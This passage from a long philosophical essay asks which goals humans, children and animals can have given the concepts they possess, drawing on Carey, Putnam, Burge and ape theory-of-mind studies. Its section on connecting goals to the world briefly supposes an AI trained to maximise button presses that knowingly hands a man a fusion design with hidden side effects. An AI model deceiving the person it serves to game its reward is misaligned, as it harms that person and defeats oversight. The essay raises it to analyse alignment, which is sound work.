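Monsó (2019) argues in *How to Tell If Animals Can Understand Death* that concepts come in degrees, whereas Premise 3 suggests that an agent either has a concept or lacks it. Children take about ten years on average to master the concept of death, but nobody thinks they have no understanding of it until then.

Monsó sets a lower limit on what counts as a concept of death. Ants carry their dead out of the nest because dead ants give off oleic acid. If an experimenter sprays a live ant with oleic acid, the others carry her out too, even while she is moving. Rats similarly bury wood sprinkled with chemicals that decaying rats give off. Monsó says that these animals discriminate the dead without classifying them *as* dead. An animal that classifies isn't tied to one cue or one response, and it can in principle discover that it has made a mistake. So an ant can't have the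 goal of getting rid of the dead, though it may have the goal of getting rid of whatever smells of oleic acid.

Developmental psychologists divide the scientific concept of death into seven components: that the dead no longer function, that this is irreversible, that all living things die, that one will die oneself, that death is inevitable, that it results from a breakdown in the body, and that its timing is unpredictable. Monsó argues that an animal needs only the first two for a minimal concept. It must expect a creature to do what living things of its kind do, and grasp that the creature no longer does these things and can't start again. To show that the other components are optional, she imagines people learning that some of them will never die. Their lives would change, but they would still mean the same thing by "Smith died."

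Different components of the concept of death make different goals possible. An animal with the minimal concept could want a rival dead, in the sense of permanently out of action. It couldn't want to die in its own bed, because it doesn't know that it will die. It also couldn't try to find out what killed its infant unless it understood that deaths have causes. So if concepts come in degrees, an animal may be able to have some goals about death but not others, and there may be no single point at which it becomes able to have goals about death.

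It isn't obvious that Monsó has put the lower limit in the right place. A British Society for the Philosophy of Science review of her later book suggests that some readers may prefer to treat two of her conditions as part of an animal's *conception* of death (what it believes about death) rather than part of the concept. Suppose a young child wants her dead hamster to wake up. If irreversibility is part of the concept, she doesn't yet understand death, and her wish is about something more like sleep. If it is part of the conception, her wish is about death, but she has a false belief about it.

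Researchers also disagree about how many animals have such concepts. *Death is common, so is understanding it* (Monsó and Osuna-Mascaró, 2020) argues that most people who study how animals respond to death assume that the concept of death is difficult and rare, partly because they take human thinking as the standard. Carey notes that a creature can fail a task because it lacks some other ability the task requires, so a failed test doesn't prove that an animal lacks the concept. For example, babies between 7 and 12 months old often look for a hidden object in the wrong place, at least partly because their self-control is immature. It is therefore much easier to show that an animal can have a goal than to show that it can't.

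### Whether learning can add concepts

Adults have concepts that babies don't seem to use, such as *electron* and *cancer*. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that they can't have learned most of them. Carey (2014), in *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought*, gives his argument in a version by the philosopher Georges Rey:

- All learning consists of forming hypotheses and confirming them.
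- A learner can form hypotheses about a new concept only by combining concepts that it already has.
- The concepts expressed by simple words like "dog" aren't combinations of other concepts.

To learn the concept *kangaroo*, a child would have to confirm a hypothesis such as "this word applies to kangaroos", which she can't form unless she already has the concept. She could form it if she could define kangaroos in simpler terms, but the third premise rules that out. So the concept must be innate, and by the same argument so must nearly all of the more than 500,000 concepts for which the *Oxford English Dictionary* has a simple word. This view is called Mad Dog Nativism.

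The first two premises alone imply a more modest conclusion, that learning can't increase *expressive power*, the range of thoughts that an agent's concepts allow it to form. A child who learns that a grandmother is the mother of a parent can now think about grandmothers more quickly, but she could have had the same thoughts before. If Fodor is right, the range of goals that an agent could ever think of is fixed before it learns anything. One agent could still have a larger goal space than another, because their innate concepts might differ.

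Carey accepts that most of these concepts can't be broken down, but she rejects the first two premises. An animal that feels sick some time after eating an unfamiliar food will avoid that food afterwards. It learns this without choosing between hypotheses. Carey thinks children learn *kangaroo* almost as easily, because they have an innate capacity for learning about kinds of object. A child only needs to see one kangaroo, take it to be a new kind of thing, and remember what it looks like. Before that, the child couldn't have had thoughts about kangaroos and so, by premise 2, couldn't have wanted to see one.

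Rey (2014) defends Fodor in *Innate and Learned* and doubts that any evidence about children could settle the question. He distinguishes *manifest* concepts, which an agent can use now, from concepts it merely *possesses*, which could become manifest. Experiments reveal only the manifest ones. Carey replies that possession in this sense is empty, because everybody agrees that a newborn has the potential to end up with the concepts she will later have. The same distinction applies to goals. A newborn could come to want democracy, so democracy belongs to her goal space if that space includes every goal she could acquire, but she may still have to learn something new before she can want it.

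### Learning to want exactly seven

Carey's main evidence that learning can increase expressive power comes from number concepts. She argues that babies have no way to represent exactly seven. They can track up to three separate objects and roughly compare larger quantities, but not precisely enough to tell 10 from 11. Toddlers also learn words such as "a" and "some", but these don't let them represent exactly seven either.

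American middle-class children learn to recite the number words, pointing at one thing after another, shortly after their second birthday. At first the words mean no more to them than "a, b, c". Then they work out what "one" means, while treating all the other number words as meaning roughly "some". They work out "two" seven to nine months later, followed by "three" and "four". Until about three and a half, a child can't put together a set of seven things when asked, or say how many there will be if someone adds one more to a set of six. Carey thinks she gets past this stage by noticing that when she counts three things, the last word she says is the word she already uses for three things. She then connects the order of the words with the order of the sets, so that each next word means one more thing and "seven" comes to mean exactly seven.

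Carey calls this process *Quinian bootstrapping*, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. The learner first memorises a set of symbols that mean little beyond their relations to each other, then gives them meaning by matching their structure to something she already understands. Mathematicians have also extended the concept of number, which once included only the positive integers, to zero, fractions, negative numbers and irrational numbers (Carey 2004, *Bootstrapping & the origin of concepts*).

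A child who doesn't yet understand "seven" can't want there to be exactly seven crackers on the table. She can still want each of her seven dolls to have a cracker, and if she puts one in front of each doll there will be seven. But if somebody takes a doll away, six crackers will satisfy her just as well. She wants the crackers to match the dolls, which doesn't require the concept of seven.

Others have tried to explain the same development without any increase in expressive power. Steven Piantadosi and colleagues (2012) wrote a computer program that learns the words "one" to "ten" only by combining concepts it starts with, including sets of one, two, three and four things and powerful general tools of logic. After considering more than 11,000 hypotheses, the program learns the words in roughly the order that children do. Carey objects that nobody has shown that small children have such tools,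 and that the number of hypotheses would grow enormously if the program also started with everything else a child knows. Her colleague Elizabeth Spelke also has doubts about bootstrapping, and in *Quinian bootstrapping or Fodorian combination?* (2011) she considers other ways in which learning language and symbols could give children the concepts of whole numbers.

Carey says she would give up the claim that learning to count increases expressive power if babies turned out to have enough logic to express arithmetic. She would then say only that learning to count makes arithmetic available for use. Which view is right makes little difference to the goals a child can have at a given age. On either view, a two-year-old can't yet want exactly seven of anything, and a typical four-year-old can. The views differ on whether the four-year-old has new concepts or has put together old ones.

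Counting words also affect which agents could have such goals. Carey reports that the Pirahã, an Amazonian people with no number words, show no sign of representing exact numbers beyond the first few. Neither do deaf adults who live among people who count but have no access to a counting system themselves. Adults in both groups lack a list of counting words, which somebody could teach them. They can do many things that a four-year-old can't, but a four-year-old who can count may be able to have a goal that they can't, such as one about exactly seven things.

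Even some animals may be able to use such a list. Irene Pepperberg spent more than 30 years training Alex, an African grey parrot. He could use the words "one" to "six" for sets of things, and she taught him to use the same words for plastic numerals. She then taught him names for the numerals 7 and 8, and that 7 was bigger than 6 and 8 bigger than 7. Nobody had told him how many things the new numerals stood for, but when Pepperberg and Carey tested him, he used their names for sets of seven and eight. Carey had thought that bootstrapping might be unique to humans, and this study helped change her mind. Alex was only one bird, and Carey doesn't know how he represented the numbers, so it isn't clear that he could have wanted exactly seven nuts rather than about seven. If he could, his training made that goal possible, and an equally clever parrot in the wild couldn't have had it.

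On Carey's account, there is a period in which a child knows a word such as "seven" but not what it means. A child of two and a half who is asked to fetch seven spoons may be eager to fetch seven, but come back with a handful. Premise 2 implies that she can't have wanted to fetch seven, because she lacks the concept. But she was trying to do what she was told, which was to fetch seven.

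## Wanting something one does not understand

If the child's father looks at the spoons she has brought and tells her that there are only five, she will probably go back for more. Perhaps she only wants to please him. But adults also want things they can't identify themselves, such as real gold or the right antibiotic, and rely on jewellers and doctors to identify them. This is the strongest objection to the threshold claim. If people can want things they have no proper concept of, then they can think of something without having the concepts that make up the thought, and the argument that some goals require difficult concepts fails at that step.

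### Elms and arthritis

The philosopher Hilary Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech. In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), he says his concept of an elm is exactly the same as his concept of a beech. Yet when he says "elm" he is talking about elms, because he belongs to a community in which some people can tell the trees apart. He calls this the division of linguistic labour. In another of his examples, most people want their wedding rings to be gold, not just look gold, though few of them could tell the difference.

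Suppose Putnam orders an elm for his garden and a dishonest nurseryman delivers a beech. He may be pleased with it for the rest of his life, but he hasn't got what he wanted, and if a botanist told him the truth he would ask for his money back. He wanted an elm, not just a tree that looked right to him or that the nurseryman called an elm.

Sometimes there are no experts to rely on. Putnam imagines a planet called Twin Earth, whose lakes and rivers contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical formula, XYZ. In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. Putnam argues that "water" already meant H2O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth, because people used the word for whatever was the same liquid as the stuff around them. It is less clear that people on Earth *wanted* H2O, because a word can be more specific than the desire someone uses it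 to express. A thirsty visitor from Earth would have been happy with XYZ, and might have stayed happy after learning that it was chemically different from the water at home.

The philosopher Tyler Burge made a similar argument about thoughts in *Individualism and the mental* (1979). A man who has had arthritis in his wrists and fingers for years tells his doctor he is afraid it has spread to his thigh. The doctor says it can't have, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, and the man accepts this. Burge then imagines the same man, with the same body, experiences and habits of speech, in a community where doctors also use "arthritis" for various other ailments, including the one in his thigh. According to Burge, this second man has no thoughts about arthritis, because none of his words means arthritis.

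The same should hold for wants. One man wants a cure for arthritis and the other wants a cure for a broader condition, although they feel and do the same things until the doctor replies. If Burge is right, two agents with identical abilities can have different goals, so an agent's goals depend partly on the people around it.

*Externalism* is the view that an agent's surroundings help determine what its words or thoughts are about. The philosopher Sarah Sawyer exaggerates slightly when she says, "We're all externalists now" (quoted in the New Statesman, 2025), since McKinsey, for one, questions whether Burge's example shows what people usually take it to show. A sceptic could say that both men want the same thing, a cure for whatever their doctors call "arthritis". Burge rejects this sort of reinterpretation, but accepting it would hardly help the threshold claim. Either way, the man's doctors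 settle the content of his goal, and he has that goal despite being wrong about what arthritis is.

Putnam does think speakers need to know something about what a word refers to. Someone who knew only that tigers are physical objects could still say "give me a tiger", and the word would refer to tigers. But if he pointed to a snowball and asked whether it was a tiger, there wouldn't be much point in discussing tigers with him, and Putnam wouldn't count him as having acquired the word. How much a speaker must know depends on the community. English speakers must know that tigers have stripes, but they needn't know the shape of an elm leaf.

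Some philosophers set a stricter condition for thinking about a thing. *The Significance of the Division of Linguistic Labor* traces a disagreement between Putnam and Gareth Evans to a principle of discrimination, which Evans accepted and Putnam rejected. The principle is roughly that to think about a thing, one must be able to distinguish it from everything else. On a generous reading, the man who orders an elm meets even this condition, because he can think of elms as the trees that botanists call "elms".

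### Goals that defer to a source

A *borrowed goal* is one whose content depends on something outside the agent's own understanding, such as an expert, a community or a later self. Putnam's elm is an example. Others name the source explicitly, such as "whatever the expert recommends" or "what I would want if I knew more".

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagines that somebody writes down a set of values, seals the description in an envelope, and builds an agent whose final goal is to realise those values as fully as possible. The agent doesn't know what the values are, but it can form hypotheses, look for evidence and act on its best guess. Bostrom also discusses a broader strategy called *indirect normativity*. Because the people who build a superintelligent machine may be badly wrong about what is worth wanting, they could give it a procedure for working out what to aim at instead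 of a list of aims. The machine would then carry out the procedure, which it would probably do better than they could.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) is the best-known proposal of this form. Yudkowsky suggests that a powerful AI should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, insofar as their wishes would then agree. His simplest example is a man who chooses box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, when the diamond is in box B. The man knows what a diamond is and is mistaken only about where this one is. But Yudkowsky allows that a person today might be unable to understand some of her extrapolated wishes. Somebody who wants her extrapolated wishes carried out could therefore want something she wouldn't recognise as good.

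This goal differs from wanting an elm, though. She would be equally satisfied with whatever her better-informed self wanted, even an outcome she can't now conceive of, whereas Putnam would not have been satisfied with a beech even if the nurseryman had recommended one. So "what I would want if I knew more" is a single, very general goal. It can lead to many more specific goals once she learns what that self would want, but until then she doesn't have each of them.

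### Values one has yet to learn

In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard discusses students who take a music appreciation class because they want to come to love classical music. Such a student can't say what is good about a symphony, because she doesn't hear it yet. If a friend asks why she is listening to one, she can't truthfully answer that it's beautiful, and getting a good mark isn't her real reason. Callard says the student acts on a *proleptic* reason, a provisional reason that she expects to understand better later. The student is trying to live up to the standards of the person she hopes to become. Callard contrasts this with ambition, in which someone pursues a kind of success he already understands, such as being rich.

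The man can get his elm and remain ignorant about trees, but the student can't succeed without losing her ignorance, because she wants to appreciate music. She already suspects, as a dog in the same room presumably does not, that there is more in the symphony than she can hear. She also knows that other people love it, and Augustine thought this sort of knowledge was enough for wanting something.

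L. A. Paul is more pessimistic about choosing what one can't yet understand. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she discusses experiences, such as becoming a parent, that teach people something they couldn't have learned in any other way and change what they care about. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains that this is a problem for rational choice because people can't compare having a child with remaining childless in the usual way. They don't know what being a parent will be like, and the experience will change them.

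Paul's argument concerns whether such choices can be rational, and people do want children. But if someone has no basis for valuing the part of parenthood she can't imagine, it is hard to see how she could want that part. Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, argue that she does have a basis. They agree with Paul that her ignorance is unusual, because she can't list the possible outcomes, let alone know which one will occur. For example, she may never have thought of a kind of tiredness that still lets a person function reasonably well. They suggest that she ask how someone exactly like her, but aware of more possibilities, would judge the outcome.

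Let v be how much she values an outcome now, and let v₁⁺, v₂⁺ and so on be the ways she might value it once she is more aware. In the simplest case,

v(outcome) = Σᵢ P(vᵢ⁺) · vᵢ⁺(outcome).

If she thinks there is a 70% chance that her more aware self would value parenthood at 10 and a 30% chance that she would value it at −4, she should now value it at 7 − 1.2 = 5.8. This simple formula applies only if she is sure that she will become more aware without changing in other ways, doesn't expect her probabilities for events to change, and doesn't mind which values she ends up with. She can base her estimates on people like her who already have children, or on how similar decisions turned out in the past.

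A sceptic may doubt that anyone could have such precise probabilities, or object that parenthood could turn a prospective parent into someone whose values she has no reason to respect. Steele and Stefánsson answer the second worry by saying that she need defer only to later selves who are more enlightened. To do this, she needs some view about which changes would be improvements, so she can't leave all of the judgement to her later selves.

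She can use their method to work out how much to value the unknown part of parenthood, and this can affect her choice. She can have a child partly because she expects to find something wonderful that she can't now conceive of, but the method doesn't enable her to take steps towards that thing rather than some other unimagined thing.

### Outcomes that nobody can describe

Economists have also worked out how an agent could care about such outcomes. In the model from *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014), an agent lists the outcomes it knows about and adds one more entry, x₀, which means "none of the above". With two available actions and two known outcomes, each action can lead to any of three entries, so there are 3 × 3 = 9 possible states of the world. The agent can fully describe only the four in which neither action leads to x₀.

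Karni and Vierø require that people be able to settle any bet once the facts are known. A promise to deliver "something nobody has thought of yet" is meaningless in a state where no such thing appears, so they allow it as a payoff only in the five states where one of the actions would lead to something new. The agent's preferences among these bets show the utility it assigns to x₀. A high utility represents excitement about the unknown, and a low one represents fear.

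One of their examples is a voyage from Spain to India. The familiar route around the Cape of Good Hope ends in either a safe arrival or a shipwreck, while sailing west might also lead to something nobody has imagined. Suppose arriving is worth 1, a shipwreck is worth 0, and ships on the familiar route arrive 80% of the time, so that route has an expected value of 0.8. If sailing west has a 30% chance of reaching India, a 40% chance of a shipwreck and a 30% chance of something unimagined, its expected value is 0.3 + 0.3 × U(x₀), where U(x₀) is the value the captain assigns to the unimagined outcome. He should go west only if U(x₀) is greater than about 1.67. His attitude to the unknown can therefore determine which route he chooses, as a goal can.

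But the goal has very little content. A captain who sails west hoping for something new doesn't thereby want to reach America. Syphilis, which Karni and Vierø mention as a European discovery, fits the description "none of the above" as well as a continent does. Since all undescribed outcomes share a single utility, the captain can't prefer one to another. Steele and Stefánsson make the related complaint that this approach reduces the value of an unknown outcome to something like the value of being surprised. A thermostat can't have even this vague goal, and a dog probably can't either, because it requires the thought that one's list of possibilities may be incomplete.

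### Connecting a goal to the world

A borrowed goal is about elms in particular only if something connects it to elms. John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* examines this connection in an idealised agent that stands in for a human. The agent's utility depends on *latent variables*, the parts of its world model that it infers instead of observing directly, such as trees and other people's happiness. Wentworth stresses that people care about the real state of these things, including whether strangers are actually happy, and not just about their own estimates.

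People may never find out whether they got what they wanted. Wentworth imagines paying someone to engrave his name on a plaque and send it out of the solar system on a spacecraft. If the engraver left his name off, Wentworth wouldn't have got what he paid for, and he might never know, even though he understands what an engraved name is. So someone can have a goal without being able to tell whether they achieved it, and this inability is not an objection to borrowed goals in particular.

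The *pointers problem* is to work out what, if anything, the variables in an agent's model correspond to in the world or in another agent's model. First, a variable needs something to correspond to. Even aliens with a completely different model of the world could discover trees, because examining one tree helps to predict what others will be like. But somebody who wants ghosts to be happy has a goal that probably concerns nothing real. Second, there has to be a way to get from the variable to the thing. Botanists provide one for elms. It is much less clear what provides one for "what I would want if I knew more". There may be no single answer, because what a person would end up wanting might depend on the order in which she learned things.

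A reader objected that a very intelligent AI would surely know what people's words refer to. The reply was that knowing isn't enough. If an AI has been trained to make a man press a button as often as possible, and he promises to press it in return for a fusion generator design, the AI may know exactly what he has in mind and still give him a design with side effects he won't notice until after he has pressed it. The reader's own example was an alien who comes to understand human happiness through a long conversation but doesn't care about it. This is the reverse of the case of the man who orders an elm, who wants one but has hardly any concept of what it is.

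### One threshold in place of many

Borrowing a concept one doesn't understand usually requires that someone else understand it. Recanati, in *Deferential Concepts*, gives the example of a student who asks her teacher whether Cicero's prose is full of synecdoches, without knowing what a synecdoche is. He argues that the teacher must either have mastered the concept or defer to someone else, and that the chain must end with someone who has mastered it. De Brabanter and Leclercq, in *From Semantic Deference to Semantic Externalism to Metasemantic Disagreement*, reply that the student relies on her teacher only for the facts, and that both defer to the best experts in rhetoric for the word's meaning. On either account, someone has to have the concept. Water in 1750 is an exception, because speakers' surroundings, rather than experts, determined what the word meant.

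The borrower also has to accept that other people can correct its use of a word. The little girl may do this when she goes back for more spoons. If she remembers her handful as a mistake once she can count, that is some evidence that she had wanted seven and not just her father's approval.

Animals probably can't borrow goals through words. Gasparri (2025) reports that the consensus was long that animals can't mean things by their signals the way people do by their words. An animal might still defer to a person without using language. A dog that follows its owner to the post office lets her choose the destination, but it would be just as happy to follow her to the bank, so the post office isn't part of what it wants. A sheepdog that watches the shepherd to see whether it has penned the right sheep comes closer to borrowing a goal, though it may only want her to be pleased.

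Someone who relies on experts to identify what he wants has trouble pursuing it when he can't consult them. A man who wants an elm but can't tell elms from beeches, alone in a wood with no guidebook, can only choose between the two at random, as he would if he wanted a beech. His goal still affects what he does, because he can take some leaves home to show a botanist. But if he could never consult anyone or learn any botany, wanting an elm would make no difference to which tree he chose.

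Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904. Steele and Stefánsson note in *Beyond Uncertainty* that some people considered imported coal a viable alternative, and that the effect on the climate played no part in the decision. A minister might have wanted to do whatever his great-grandchildren would thank him for. Hydropower would have served that goal, partly because of its effect on the climate. But he couldn't ask his great-grandchildren, so that effect couldn't have been his reason for choosing it.

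Borrowing therefore replaces many thresholds with roughly one, the ability to defer to others. A person who can defer doesn't need to master botany to want an elm or medicine to want a cure for arthritis, although she needs to know enough not to mistake a snowball for a tiger. An agent that can't defer gains nothing from having experts nearby. A dog lives among people who understand promises, but it still can't want one kept. For agents that can defer, the old thresholds apply mainly to what they can do without help. The man in the wood can want an elm without knowing any botany, but he needs to learn some to pick one out by himself.

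## Goals about other minds and about one's own

The sheepdog that watches the shepherd may only want her to be pleased, and the little girl with the spoons may only want to please her father. These goals are about another creature's state of mind, and it isn't obvious that a dog or a two-year-old can have them. The dog may want something simpler, such as a pat and a friendly voice.

The shepherd usually pats the dog when she is pleased, but she may be delighted and too tired to show it, or furious and pat the dog out of habit. A dog that wants her to be pleased gets what it wants in the first case but not the second, and the reverse is true of a dog that wants pats. This difference can affect what the dog does only if the dog represents her pleasure separately from the signs of it. Similarly, if a baby stops crying because it is too exhausted to continue, that will satisfy someone who only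 wants the crying to stop, but not someone who wants the baby to feel better.

Psychologists call the ability to attribute mental states to oneself and others *theory of mind*. An agent seems to need it to want anyone to believe, feel or want something, but not to want them to behave in a certain way. Hunger can lead a lamb to milk without the lamb thinking of milk, and a similar mechanism might make an animal respond to distress in its young. But that mechanism would have to respond to cries and postures, and it probably exists because it kept the young alive, not because it made them feel better.

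### Orders of intentionality

Suppose I am a burglar dressed as a caretaker, my partner is hiding in a storeroom, and a guard is standing at the door. Following Dennett, philosophers count the mental states nested inside one another, starting with the agent's own, and call the total the *order of intentionality*.

| Goal | Order | An outcome that would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| I want the guard to leave | First | His shift ends and he goes home |
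| I want him to believe the room is empty | Second | He believes it, but stays to eat his sandwich |
| I want him to believe that I believe it is empty | Third | He thinks I am sincere but have overlooked someone |

Each outcome in the last column satisfies only the goal in its own row, so the three goals are different. In a burglary they form a single plan, because the guard is more likely to leave if he believes the room is empty, and more likely to believe that if he thinks I believe it. The higher-order goals here are only means of getting him to leave, but people can also have such goals for their own sake. A man who has wronged a dying friend may want her to believe that he is sorry, although she will never act on that belief. This is a third-order goal, and no behaviour of hers could satisfy it without the belief.

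Adults have trouble with long chains of this kind. The psychologists Peter Kinderman, Robin Dunbar and Richard Bentall had 77 undergraduates listen to stories about people's tangled beliefs and intentions and then answer questions. The students made many more mistakes on the most deeply nested questions than on shallower ones, although they could follow long chains of ordinary facts. Writers often cite this as evidence that most people can manage about five orders.

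Cathleen O'Grady and colleagues (2015) thought that earlier studies had seriously flawed methods. They found that people could follow at least seven levels of nesting, and that following them may be easier when actors play out the scene than when a narrator describes it. So the limit in the older study may have had as much to do with keeping track of awkward sentences as with understanding minds. There may still be a limit. A person can say that she wants Ann to think that Bob hopes that Carol suspects that Dave knows, but if she can't tell which outcomes would satisfy that goal, she can't use it to decide what to do.

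### Mistaken Max

The standard test of whether a child understands belief comes from Wimmer and Perner (1983). A boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in one cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it somewhere else. The child being tested, who has seen all this, has to say where Maxi will look when he comes back. The right answer is the first cupboard, so a child can't pass just by saying where the chocolate is.

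Wimmer and Perner tested children aged three to nine on two stories like this. None of the three-year-olds got both right, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine. In the stories, Maxi then wanted either to mislead a rival about where the chocolate was or to tell a friend the truth. Children who had understood Maxi's mistake usually worked out what he would say to each. A child who doesn't yet see that people can be mistaken can hardly want to make someone mistaken, though she may say untrue things because doing so has kept her out of trouble before.

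A child who gives the wrong answer may still have the concept of belief. Bloom and German (2000) point out that to answer correctly, she also has to follow two characters through a story, work out that one of them couldn't have seen the chocolate being moved, and remember where it was before as well as where it is now.

A right answer may not prove that she has the concept either. In experiments that Medical Xpress (2021) reports, the mother leaves the chocolate where Maxi put it, and young children still say he will look in the other box. According to the psychologist William Fabricius, they connect knowing with what a person can see at the moment. Since Maxi can't see into the boxes when he returns, they expect him to get it wrong. In the usual version of the test, that reasoning happens to give the right answer. Fabricius concludes that children don't understand mental representation until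 they are six or seven.

Some goals about minds don't require understanding that people can be wrong. Rakoczy, a developmental psychologist, describes the view that younger children have a "perception-goal" psychology, in which they understand that people can see and aim at different things, but not that people can have false beliefs about the world. A three-year-old with that understanding could want her father to see her drawing, but she couldn't want him to think that her brother had drawn it.

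### Chimpanzees and what a rival can see

Chimpanzees may have something like the three-year-old's understanding. In *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see*, Hare, Call and colleagues (2000) placed two pieces of food between a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee. Both animals could see one piece, but a barrier hid the other from the dominant. Dominants took almost all the food they could easily see and reach, so the hidden piece was the subordinate's better chance, and subordinates preferred to go for it. To rule out the possibility that subordinates were simply reacting to the dominant heading for the visible piece, the experimenters gave them a short head start, so that they had to choose before the dominant came in.

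Hare, Call and Tomasello (2001), in *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?*, varied whether the dominant chimpanzee had watched the experimenter hide the food. Subordinates were more likely to approach the food if the dominant hadn't. This suggested that they took account of what their rival had seen a little earlier as well as what it could see now. But Braeuer, Call and Tomasello repeated the test of seeing in *Chimpanzees really know what others can see in a competitive situation*, and found the same preference in only some arrangements of the room.

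The subordinates wanted food, and they used what the dominant could see as information about how to get it. So even if they understood seeing, these experiments don't show that they wanted their rival to see or not see anything. Hare and colleagues (2006) came closer to showing this. Eight chimpanzees competed with a human for food and chose to approach it by routes hidden from the human, sometimes taking a longer way round. A chimpanzee that takes a detour to stay hidden seems to be acting on a goal about what somebody sees, although only as a means to the food.

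### Reading behaviour or reading minds

The psychologist Daniel Povinelli has long argued that none of this requires animals to think about minds. A chimpanzee can only tell what a rival sees from cues such as which way the rival is facing and whether anything blocks its view. If the chimpanzee has learned that rivals go for food they have been facing, it will make exactly the choices that Hare and colleagues observed. Crediting it with an idea of seeing as well adds nothing to the explanation. In 2007, Derek Penn and Povinelli extended this criticism to all the existing evidence for theory of mind in animals.

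If they are right, a chimpanzee that takes a detour wants to avoid having the human face it with a clear line to its body. This is a goal about bodies in space, and the chimpanzee can have it without any concept of a mind.

One easily tested behavioural explanation is that subordinates avoid any food a dominant has looked at, as if its gaze had spoiled the food. The review *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* describes how Juliane Kaminski and colleagues tested this "evil eye" explanation with a game in which two chimpanzees took turns choosing from three buckets. Both had seen food go into one bucket, but only the subject had seen food go into another. When the competitor had already chosen behind a screen, subjects avoided the bucket both knew about, since its food was probably gone. A fear of food that a rival has looked at does not easily explain this. Subjects could still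 have followed a rule that rivals take food they were facing when it disappeared.

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposed a test that would be much harder to pass with such rules. The animal first learns from its own experience whether it can see through new goggles or a new screen. Then it watches another individual behind one. The see-through version looks the same from the outside as the opaque one, so the other individual's behaviour provides no clue, and the animal has to draw on its own experience of looking through it.

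Chimpanzees have had mixed results on this test. They showed no preference between begging from a person in a see-through mask and begging from one in an opaque mask. But Karg and colleagues (2015) found that chimpanzees competing for food tried to steal it from behind a screen they knew to be opaque rather than from behind an identical-looking one they had seen through. Dogs seem to do worse, since *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* reports that they failed. This is another reason to doubt that the sheepdog wants the shepherd to be pleased, although a dog that doesn't understand screens could still understand something about moods.

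### Apes watching a man look for King Kong

For a long time apes failed every test of whether they understand that others can be wrong. Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2016), in *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs*, tried a method that didn't require the animals to choose anything. Chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans sipped juice and watched videos while a camera tracked their eyes. In one video, a man sees King Kong (a person in an ape suit) hide in one of two haystacks, then goes indoors for a stick. While the man is gone, King Kong runs away. The man returns and walks towards a point midway between the haystacks. If the apes understand what he believes, they should look at the haystack where he last saw King Kong.

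Of the 40 apes that watched this video, 30 looked at one of the haystacks during the man's approach, and 20 of those looked first at the correct one. Chance would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in ten (p = 0.098). In another video, King Kong hides a stone in one of two boxes, and 17 of 22 apes looked first at the box where the man would have thought the stone was (p = 0.016). When the researchers showed the haystack video to the same apes again, the split was 19 to 12, which is weak evidence by itself (p = 0.28).

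Krupenye and colleagues concede that the apes could in principle have been following a rule that people look for things where they last saw them. So in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*, Kano, Krupenye and colleagues combined the videos with Heyes's test. Forty-seven apes got to know a white cloth screen, which was opaque for some and a mesh that others could see through from close up. All then watched a video in which the man hides behind a similar screen while King Kong takes the stone away. If an ape thinks the man can see through the screen, it has no reason to expect him to look in the original box.

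The apes' first looks did not differ between the two groups. But apes that had found the screen opaque looked longer at the original box than at the other one, while those that had seen through it didn't (p = 0.033 for the difference between the groups, based on the 30 apes that looked at either box). The simplest rule can't explain this, because all the apes watched the man do the same things. A defender of Povinelli's position could propose that the apes used a more complicated rule, that people look for things where they last had a clear line to them, and had learned which screens block such lines. Kano and colleagues accept that their results don't exclude this.

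Even if the apes were reading minds, they might not fully understand belief. Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill have suggested that people have a simple, fast system for tracking where someone last encountered an object, and that apes might have one too. Such a system would let an ape predict where the man will search, but not understand that someone could mistake one thing for another. An ape with only this system might want a rival to keep acting as if a banana were in its old place, but it couldn't want the rival to mistake a real banana for a plastic one.

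The ape results also depend on a method that has proved unreliable with children. Researchers first used the looking test with two-year-olds, in a 2007 study that many people took to show that children understand false beliefs long before they can answer questions about Maxi. Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018), in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, failed to replicate the result with 48 children and then again with 78. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, included two of the original researchers and used the original videos, but found no evidence that the 160 toddlers in their sample were predicting the action at all.

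Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025) addressed an easier question in the largest study so far, *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*. In laboratories in many countries, they tested whether people's eye movements differ depending on whether the person they are watching knows where an object is. The eye movements of 703 adults did differ, but those of 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months didn't, at least not in the way the researchers had predicted, although toddlers in pilot studies had correctly anticipated simple actions. The researchers leave it open whether the toddlers lack the understanding or the test fails to reveal it.

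It would be odd if apes understood false beliefs and human two-year-olds didn't even distinguish knowledge from ignorance. Kano and colleagues think the drama on screen helped, since an ape may care about it more than a toddler does. But the two ape studies were run by heavily overlapping teams, and most of the apes took part in both, so an independent replication would be very useful. For now there is decent evidence that chimpanzees take account of what others can see, weaker evidence that they take account of what others wrongly believe, and no good evidence that any of them has ever wanted another animal to have a false belief.

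### Wanting to want something else

An agent can also have goals about its own mind. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described two drug addicts. One hates his addiction. He wants the drug but also wants that desire not to move him to act. The other has the same craving and doesn't care whether he has it or acts on it. Frankfurt called the second kind of agent a *wanton*, and thought that all animals and small children are wantons.

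The unwilling addict has what Frankfurt called a *second-order volition*, a desire that a particular desire should lead to action. This is only one kind of desire about a desire. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory* recounts his example of a psychologist who treats addicts and would like to know what craving a drug is like. She wants to have the craving, but she doesn't want it to lead her to take the drug.

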